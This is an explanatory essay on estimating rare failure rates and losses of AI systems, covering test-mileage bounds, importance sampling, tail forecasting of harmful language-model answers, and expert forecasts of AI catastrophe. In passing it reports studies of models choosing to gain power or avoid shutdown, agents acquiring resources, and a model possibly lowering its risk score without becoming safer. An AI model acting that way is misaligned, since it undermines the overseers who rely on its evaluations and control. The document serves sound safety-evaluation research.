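Self-driving cars have now driven far enough that we can compare their record with the theory. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule of three gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

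Measuring the death rate is harder than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate below that of human drivers. Google's test fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles by then.

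Waymo, which grew out of that fleet, had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. It added 50 million of those miles in three months, so at the same pace it would have passed 275 million in early July.

Waymo's record does not complete RAND's test, which requires driving without a death. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to separate fatal crashes from other serious ones in its statistics. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million.

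Waymo claims 95% fewer serious or fatal crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58, a gap too large to be chance. But the 58 is based on Waymo's own estimate of how people would have driven. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also reports critics' objection that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

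An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. So a bound calculated from miles in Phoenix might not hold in Austin.

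### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes independent trials, an unchanged system, test conditions like those of real use, and a detector that catches every failure. If any assumption is false, 3,000 trials with no detected failures may not support a bound of 0.1%.

Testers can easily produce thousands of trials by rewording a few questions. If a company writes 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and the system treats all wordings of a question alike, the company really has only 100 trials, and its bound is 3%.

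After any update to the system, the version in use is no longer the version that passed the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so confidence has to come from running the repaired version for a long time without trouble. A company that updates its model every month has to repeat its 3,000 trials every month or find other evidence that the update did no harm. Waymo's miles have the same weakness if its software changed while the cars were driving them.

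A change in how people use the system can be just as damaging. Suppose unusual refund requests made up 1% of the test, or 30 trials, so the bound for those requests alone is about 10%. If a wave of cancelled flights raises their share to 20% of real use, the overall failure rate could be 2%, twenty times the original bound. If the test included none of these requests, it puts no bound on their failure rate. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a bug in a search routine in the standard library of the programming language Java that went unnoticed for nine years because it appears only when the routine searches a very large list.

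An imperfect detector also raises the bound. If a clean test limits the rate of detected failures to 0.1%, but the detector catches only half of all failures, the true rate could be as high as 0.2%. If it catches one in ten, the true rate could be as high as 1%. More trials can make up for a detector that misses failures at random, but not for one that always misses a whole category. For example, a detector that checks only whether a chatbot's answers are polite will never catch an invented refund rule.

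### The chance that the argument is wrong

A company can rarely be certain that all four assumptions hold. When the estimated risk is very small, this doubt can matter more than the estimate. Ord and colleagues write X for a catastrophe and A for the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. In one example, the report puts this at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure.

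A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model of biomedical publishing, that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A paper can also be seriously flawed without being retracted. Another study checked samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription, though a rounding error need not change a conclusion.

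Nearly any correction to a risk estimate of one in a billion would raise it, because the estimate can be too high by at most one in a billion. A flawed argument for an estimate of 30% might just as easily have overstated the risk as understated it.

The formula applies to a company that has completed 3 billion trials without detecting a failure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that its detector cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, and that if it can't, the system fails that way once in 10,000 uses. The overall chance of failure is then about one in a million per use, a thousand times the zero-failure bound. Another 3 billion trials with the same detector would barely change that estimate. The company would do better to build a second, independent detector, since Ord and colleagues point out that a separate argument for the same conclusion makes it less likely that every argument is flawed.

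### Long agent tasks

Some harms require an agent to complete several steps, and the agent may get many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a clean test, meaning one in which the agent does not succeed, can guarantee about a whole series of attempts. The paper divides dangerous tasks, such as an agent acquiring resources for itself, into milestones that the agent must pass in order. Testers start the agent at each milestone and see whether it gets past.

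Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse a published test in which two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 each failed ten times at each of four milestones. Each model's forty failures are consistent, at 97.5% confidence, with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone. At that upper limit, the chance of passing all four in a row is 0.088^4, or about 0.006%.

If every failed attempt at a milestone sends the agent back to the start, it can finish only by passing all four milestones in a row. The forty results then guarantee that its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 milestone attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same results guarantee the 1% bound for only 10 attempts. An agent that saves its work between attempts is probably closer to the second case.

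The difference in the number of clean results needed grows with the number of attempts. To keep the chance of finishing a four-milestone task below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers need about 1,200 clean results if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none.

These guarantees require that the agent in real use never has a better chance at a milestone than it had in the test, whatever has happened before. The test cannot check this. For example, an agent might get past every milestone if someone has left a password in a file, which happens 1% of the time, and otherwise get past none. Separate tests of each milestone would show a 1% success rate. Treating the milestones as independent would put the chance of passing two in a row at 0.01%, but the true chance is 1%.

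### Bounds for a single query

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one fixed query makes a model produce a specified behaviour, in this case a harmful answer. The upper bound comes from ordinary sampling and is a version of the zero-failure bound when no harmful answer appears. The paper's new contribution is a lower bound.

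A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the exact probability of that answer. The algorithm searches the tree of possible answers, favouring branches where the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful answers, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true probability of a harmful answer is at least this sum, and may be higher because the search may have missed some.

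In one experiment with a small model from Meta's Llama family, 1,000 tokens of ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers, which gave an upper bound of about 5% on the probability of one. With the same number of tokens, the search proved a lower bound of about 6 in 10 million. If ten million people sent that query, the model would give at least six harmful answers on average. The true probability could lie anywhere between the two bounds, and the upper one is about 80,000 times the lower.

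Each experiment takes only about an hour on one H100, a processor commonly used for AI. But a lower bound can prove only that a model is too dangerous, not that it is safe enough. This bound also covers a single query and depends on the detector, which in these experiments was a short list of forbidden words. Estimating the risk across many queries requires other methods, some of which use more information from each trial than whether it passed or failed.

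### From probability to expected loss

A bound on p limits the expected loss only if there is also a maximum loss per failure. If that maximum is M, the expected loss per use is at most p × M. The table shows the resulting bound on the expected loss over a million uses.

| Clean trials | Highest p at 95% confidence | M = 500 dollars | M = 100,000 dollars | No maximum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500,000 dollars | 100 million dollars | no bound |
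| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5,000 dollars | 1 million dollars | no bound |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.50 dollars | 100 dollars | no bound |

Testing does not improve the last column, because without a maximum the mean loss per failure may be infinite, as it is when alpha is 1 or less. With a maximum M, a company can lower the bound by reducing M or by running more trials without a failure. Cutting M from 100,000 to 500 dollars lowers the bound by a factor of 200. Testing would take 600,000 trials without a failure, instead of 3,000, to lower it as much. The smaller M is a real maximum only if it covers all the harm a failure can do and something enforces it, such as a payment limit outside the model's control.

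Even then, the actual loss can be far above the expected loss. Suppose p is 0.1% because there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a faulty update makes the refund agent overpay every customer by 500 dollars. Over a million uses, the expected loss is 500,000 dollars, as in the table. But the company will lose either nothing or 500 million dollars, unless it also limits the total the agent can pay out.

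## Experiments that estimate rare failures of language models

A language model may answer a query safely on one trial and harmfully on another. The chance of a harmful answer is called the elicitation probability. If it is 1 in 100 for one query and 1 in a billion for another, a single trial of each will probably go well, and a test that records only passes and failures will treat both queries as safe. Measuring the probabilities would show that the first query is ten million times as likely as the second to get a harmful answer.

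Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failing prompts a short test can miss. They ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and 4,923 of the prompts produced no unsafe answer. In a separate run with 150 tries per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 (16%) produced at least one. The overall share of unsafe answers was almost the same with five tries (7.50%) as with 150 (7.54%), so five tries were enough to estimate the average but not to find every prompt that can fail. Some of the 790 may be false alarms, because one wrongly flagged answer in 150 tries is enough to count a prompt as failing. One of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and found that about 19% of those the automated judge had flagged as unsafe were safe.

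Giving a language model the same request many times can reveal failures that a single try can miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports an experiment that gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it chose words at random, weighted by their probability, and had 10,000 tries at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

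Repeated sampling is a slow way to measure small probabilities. If testers care about only one answer, they can instead calculate its exact probability from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, even if the answer would appear only once in a trillion tries.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures among far more queries than they had tested. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models in their experiments. Their method starts by measuring the elicitation probability p of each test query and converting it to a score:

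score = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a p of 0.0001 gives a score of −2.22, 0.01 gives −1.53, 0.5 gives 0.37 and 0.99 gives 4.60. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a forecaster can extend it as far as necessary without forecasting a probability above 1.

The forecaster then takes the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 should score as high as the highest of these, and about one in 100 should score as high as the tenth. The forecaster fits a straight line to these ten points by least squares:

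log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

To forecast the risk of the riskiest of n queries, the forecaster sets the share to 1/n, solves for the score, which is −(log n + b)/a, and converts it back to a probability. The straight line relating the log of the share to the score is the thin-tailed case of extreme value theory, applied to scores instead of losses.

Suppose p on the line is 0.01% for the riskiest query in 100 and 0.1% for the riskiest in 1,000. The rest of the forecast can be calculated from these two values.

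| Number of queries | Forecast elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of p by the same proportion, here a quarter, so p grows more slowly as it approaches 100%.

The same line yields two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The other is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries fails when the model answers each once:

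aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

If 100,000 queries each have a p of 1 in 100,000, the aggregate risk is about 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because calculating it takes little compute. They fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, then compared the forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

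Forecasts of the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the measured value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

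Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a company to release a system that it should have held back. The straight line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A log-normal alternative, which fits a bell-shaped curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest, underestimated it in 72%. When forecasting how common high-risk queries are from a test that contains none, the log-normal method was wrong by an average factor of 2,000 to 11,000, depending on the size of the test, compared with 6 or 7 for the line. The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the extremes.

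Besides requests for dangerous information, Jones and colleagues studied misaligned choices, which a model can make even when the user means no harm. They wrote two-option questions in which one option would, for instance, give the model more power or help it avoid a shutdown. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet these questions under different standing instructions, such as telling it to act as a medical or sales assistant. A company that writes such instructions for its product might unintentionally make a misaligned choice more likely.

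The line's forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the log-normal. The gap was smaller, 14 points against 18, when no instruction in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a forecast matters most. The line's estimate of the share of instructions that would push the probability above 50% was off by a factor of about 11, and the log-normal's by a factor of more than 12,000. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

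The experiments tested Claude 3 models, which newer models have long since replaced, and other models wrote nearly all of the queries. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, while popular models answer billions of queries a day. The test and deployment queries also came from the same pool, whereas real users change what they ask as they learn what a system can do, so the experiments don't measure the effects of distribution shift.

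### When the test lacks a kind of query

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the same forecast on real messages. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In one example, which they picked for its large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

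They trace the error to three sources. The first is chance, because a different test set would have had a different top ten. With the settings that Jones and colleagues used, chance tends to make forecasts too high, which may explain why most of the errors in the original experiments were overestimates. The second is curvature in the true tail, which makes a straight-line forecast too high or too low. The third is the absence of a rare kind of query from the test set, which always makes the forecast too low.

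Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusually risky kind. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 real queries will contain about ten. If the test contains none, and common queries provide no information about the risky ones, no analysis of the test results can correct a forecast of failures among the 100,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. At each step, they randomly split the training queries into a small set and a large one, use the small set to forecast how risky the riskiest queries in the large set are, and adjust the model to reduce the error. However, a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from 11% to over 50%. To prevent this,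 their main method blocks adjustments that would raise a query's risk score.

In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. On passwords the model had not seen before, training with the new method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while ordinary training to reduce the risk cut it less than sixfold. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new method cut the error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training.

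The password result has limited practical use because training also made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely, and a company has little need for an accurate forecast of a risk that small. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible is a better test of whether risk can become more predictable without almost disappearing. On the toxic prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a little under half. The largest language model in the training experiments had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

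A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of one model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. Ordinary safety training also eliminated the leaks.

### How importance sampling works

All these forecasts require the elicitation probabilities of the test queries. Calculating the probability of one exact answer takes little compute, but a harmful answer can have countless forms. When Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword, they had to sample 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million answers in all. Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed by drawing them from a distribution in which the rare event is more common and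 then reweighting the results.

Suppose a chatbot states an invented refund rule in 1 of every 10,000 answers. A thousand ordinary samples have about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. To estimate the failure rate, testers can instead sample from an altered version of the chatbot that states the rule much more often. They weight each failure by its probability in the original chatbot divided by its probability in the altered one, then divide the sum of the weights by the total number of samples.

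| Answer | Probability in the original | Probability in the altered version | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 samples | Expected sum of weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.00006 | 0.05 | 0.0012 | 50 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.00003 | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 150 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The expected weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct value, 0.0001. But a typical run will not contain C, so its estimate will be about 0.00009. About one run in 1,000 will contain C once, and C's weight of 10 will raise the estimate to about 0.01, roughly 100 times too high. The method is right on average, but a single run's estimate can be far off if the altered version rarely fails in the ways that the original does. If C had been the original's main way of failing, nearly every run would have given an estimate far too low.

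### A benchmark with known answers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a benchmark for comparing such estimators. The task was to estimate the probability that a random input would make a model choose a particular token. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers, and always chose their most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

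They found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimator was allowed 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens. At 1 in a billion, the 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples, so even the value treated as true can easily be wrong by half.

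Two of the estimators used importance sampling to find inputs that triggered the token. Two others fitted a curve to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated it, which doesn't require finding such an input. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and judged importance sampling less favourably. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. The original error measure is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted every estimator's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

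Parulekar and Liu introduced an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, their new estimator did best on two of the three models and about tied for best on the third. With a much heavier penalty for underestimates, one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods did better, because it tends to overestimate. A company deciding how much money to reserve might reasonably prefer such a method, unless its overestimates are so large that nobody takes them seriously. An estimate of zero is worse for the company than no estimate, because it looks like proof of safety.

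### Estimates for larger models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It estimates the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a fixed query produces a harmful answer, whatever its wording. The researchers sampled from altered versions of each model that were more likely to misbehave. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

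The researchers compared 1,000-sample estimates with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary samples per query, and most estimates agreed closely with the counts. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting for similar accuracy. But when the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a direct count of 10,000 samples has about a 37% chance of finding no failures, and the researchers excluded queries with a count of zero from the comparison. The check is therefore weakest for the rarest failures. The method also requires access to the model's weights and depends on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

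The researchers ran the same comparison on inventing facts and agreeing with users too readily, two kinds of failure that need no harmful request. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The test used only 20 questions for each kind of failure, and these were leading questions because ordinary ones trigger the failures too rarely to check the estimates by direct counting.

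Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each harmful request. For one request, rewording raised the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. An estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

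Estimates for many wordings work better. The researchers used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. This was an easy test, because the larger group was only about twice the size of the smaller one and a random split would have put rewordings of the same request in both. Forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000 is much harder.

### Measuring a failure where it is common

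Safety training can make a failure so rare that testers can no longer tell how well the training worked. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies this problem using programming mistakes. In one example, a model should write code that takes the same time to compare two secret values whatever they are, but it sometimes writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information.

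ALE uses a series of versions of the model, from the safety-trained one to versions that often make the mistake. It measures the failure rate in one version where failures are common. From the probabilities of the failing answers, it calculates how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes at that point in the series. It then extends the logarithm in a straight line back to the safety-trained model.

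Suppose that 12% of answers fail at the chosen point and that the failure rate falls fivefold with each step back. After five steps, the rate will be about 1 in 26,000. If it actually falls sixfold with each step, the rate should be about 1 in 65,000. A small error in the slope changes the estimate more the further the line extends.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 of ALE's estimates against direct counts, each of which included at least five failures. The rarest failures occurred a few times in 100,000 answers. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of the 41 cases. Each batch had 1,024 answers that had to be labelled as correct or faulty. For the 29 estimates on short pieces of code, ALE used about 14,000 labelled answers and 36,000 unlabelled ones in total. A version of importance sampling needed about 56,000, all labelled, but its typical error was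 a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE. Counting failures directly took roughly 350,000 answers for the secret-comparison example alone.

Importance sampling did much worse on longer programs that could fail in several ways. For one program, the altered model produced none of the safety-trained model's failures, and an importance-sampling estimate was about one-seventieth of the direct count. For another, an estimate was 11 times too high because a single rare failure dominated it, as answer C can in the toy example. ALE's worst estimates on the longer programs were eight times too low and five times too high. These results all come from one model with 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well they carry over to larger systems.

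### Reaching severe behaviour in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) grades answers on a scale, whereas the estimators described so far sort them into failures and successes. It estimates an exceedance probability, which is the probability that an answer's score is above a given threshold. It studies how models can waste computing resources by writing extremely long responses or by repeating themselves.

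Their method breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. For response length, it starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% that produce the longest responses. It then generates variations on those prompts, discards any whose responses are shorter than the shortest one kept, and again keeps the top 10%. It repeats this until enough responses pass the target length, then multiplies the shares from each round to estimate the probability of a response that long. The new estimator from Parulekar and Liu works on the same principle but searches a model's internal states instead of prompts.

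With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the minimum length rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. In the last group, 33.5% of responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a response that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 responses, and only about one in that many ordinary samples would have reached the target. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights, so an outsider can apply it to a commercial model.

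Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four cases. They ran it five times in each case, and the average of the five estimates always fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They don't claim that the method is accurate for events much rarer than those they checked.

A larger problem is the choice of prompts. Eshra and colleagues generate theirs by using a small language model to map random numbers to tokens, and the resulting prompts look little like what customers write. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The researchers say that the estimates can be used to compare models on the same prompts but do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

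### From an output to a loss

Response length is a kind of severity, but even a long response costs little. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a 20,000-token response costs 20 cents. The other experiments do not measure severity. They count each wrong answer once, whether it misleads one customer about a small refund or causes a company to lose its database. The language-model experiments also examine single responses, while an agent can do harm through a long series of actions.

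Testers could use importance sampling to estimate expected loss by multiplying each failure's weight by its cost. Suppose that answers A and B in the toy example each cost 500 dollars, but C costs 10 million dollars. The true expected loss is then about 100 dollars per answer, nearly all of it from C. A typical run of 1,000 samples would not include C, so its estimate would be about 4.5 cents.

Better sampling could find C more often but could not show that C costs 10 million dollars. The cost depends on who relies on the answer, what the system is allowed to do and how long the error goes unnoticed. The model's probabilities don't include this information, so someone has to supply it from loss records or judgment.

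## Expert forecasts and scenario models of AI losses

Records of AI losses are sparse, so forecasters often have to rely on judgment. They can ask experts how much harm to expect, or describe how an accident might unfold and estimate each step. Both methods can be used to estimate the size of a failure that nobody has seen, but there is hardly any way yet to check those estimates.

### The MIT Delphi study

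Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

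For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, two of which appear in the table.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | minor injuries at most | under 10,000 |
| Minor | serious injuries but no deaths | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | 1 million to 100 million |
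| Severe | up to 1 million deaths | 100 million to 10 billion |
| Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | 100 billion to 10 trillion or more |

The other eight include loss of privacy and damage to democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the researchers raised the threshold for a financial catastrophe after a pilot test and left the level below unchanged.

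The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions. With "pragmatic" precautions, which the experts had to imagine for themselves, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table shows the chance of catastrophe for four risks that include accidents.

| Risk | No extra precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---:|---:|
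| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Unsafe systems released because of competition | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |

The last category mixes accidents with misuse. The first covers false information that a system generates by mistake, such as an invented refund rule, and experts put its chance of catastrophe at 12.8%. This is not the probability that losses will exceed 100 billion dollars or a given number of deaths, because a "global breakdown of truth and trust" also counts as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have had different harms in mind.

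The question also mixes frequency with severity. Experts estimate how much harm a risk will cause over five years, but not how many failures will cause it. An expert who expects a million small errors might therefore give the same answer as one who expects a single disaster.

The published 95% interval for false information, 8.9% to 18.1%, measures only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If all of them are too pessimistic, surveying more experts like them will narrow the interval around the wrong number. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts) did.

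### Why the severity score misleads

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* ranks risks by an average score, from 1 for negligible harm to 5 for catastrophic harm. In one example, the five levels receive 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points, for a score of 2.55. A risk with 45 points on minor harm, 55 on substantial harm and none on catastrophic harm would have the same score.

If typical losses at the five levels are $1,000, $100,000, $10 million, $1 billion and $1 trillion, the first risk has an expected loss of about $50 billion and the second about $5.5 million, a 9,000-fold difference that the score doesn't reflect. Nearly all of the $50 billion comes from the 5% chance of catastrophe. The real results show the same weakness, with dangerous capabilities scoring 3.49 and false information 3.44, although dangerous capabilities had a much higher chance of catastrophe.

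The probabilities of catastrophe are more useful than the scores for judging the largest losses, and they can be partly checked in 2030. Assuming no extra precautions, the panel gives 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six at least 5%. These minimums add up to 2.1, so the panel in effect expects at least two of the 24 risks to become catastrophic, although a single event might count under several of them.

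The chance of reaching 2030 without any catastrophe would be at most 11% if the risks were independent, but could be as high as 78.5% if one event could trigger all of them. Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophes to be correlated, but did not ask the panel for the chance of at least one. Five years without a catastrophe would be evidence against the panel's estimates, but how strong depends on the correlation, which nobody estimated.

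### Forecasting platforms

Questions on public forecasting websites are narrower. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction before 2032 would kill at least 100 people or cost at least $1 billion. They gave a 25% chance of one that would kill at least 1,000 people or cost at least $200 billion. These forecasts predate the agent incidents of summer 2026 and may have changed since.

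An accident counts only if the AI behaved unexpectedly. It does not count if somebody ordered it or if it happened because people failed to monitor the system properly. These conditions exclude many accidents that an insurer would have to pay for. A forecaster who thinks a billion-dollar loss is nearly certain could reasonably give a lower probability because the loss might not qualify.

The two Metaculus forecasts imply values for alpha. If disasters are independent, an 80% chance of at least one smaller disaster means that about 1.6 are expected, and a 25% chance of at least one larger disaster means that about 0.29 are expected. The larger disasters are therefore 5.6 times as rare. Their threshold is ten times as high in deaths, which implies an alpha of 0.75, or 200 times as high in money, which implies 0.32. Either value would give an infinite mean. But the forecasters probably did not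 have a loss curve in mind, and the gap between the two values comes from the wording of the questions.

Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, has had similar questions with fewer participants. In early 2025 its traders gave a 55% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance that one would kill at least 10,000. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Each question had fewer than 15 traders, so nobody had much reason to correct the error.

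On another Manifold question, traders put the chance of AI causing at least a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage before 2030 at 32%, counting misuse as well as accidents. The Delphi panel's estimates would imply a chance of at least 89% if the risks were independent, so the two forecasts are compatible only if most of the panel's catastrophes overlap.

Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a weak test, because anything from 1% to 100% is within an order of magnitude of 10%. They also mention much lower estimates, of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, from forecasting tournaments, including one run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They note, however, that their threshold was a million deaths, while the institute's was 800 million.

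The difference in thresholds could explain the whole gap. If deaths followed a Pareto law with an alpha between 0.5 and 1, a 10% chance of more than a million deaths would imply a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of more than 800 million. Forecasts that seem to conflict about the danger of AI may therefore fit the same distribution. This calculation assumes that the Delphi experts were thinking of deaths.

These forecasts don't yet amount to a track record. The Metaculus questions can't resolve "no" before 2032, and traders have little reason to tie up money in a question that will take decades to settle. Each question will also provide only one yes-or-no result when it settles.

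### Simulating an accident in three steps

A scenario model starts from a possible accident. Suppose a company wants to estimate how much its refund agent could lose in a year because of a faulty update. Three things would have to go wrong, and the company gives each a range of probabilities.

| Step | Range | Average |
|---|---:|---:|
| An update makes the agent apply an invented refund rule | 10% to 30% a year | 20% |
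| The daily check of payments misses the error | 20% to 80% | 50% |
| The payment limit fails to stop the agent | 10% to 30% | 20% |

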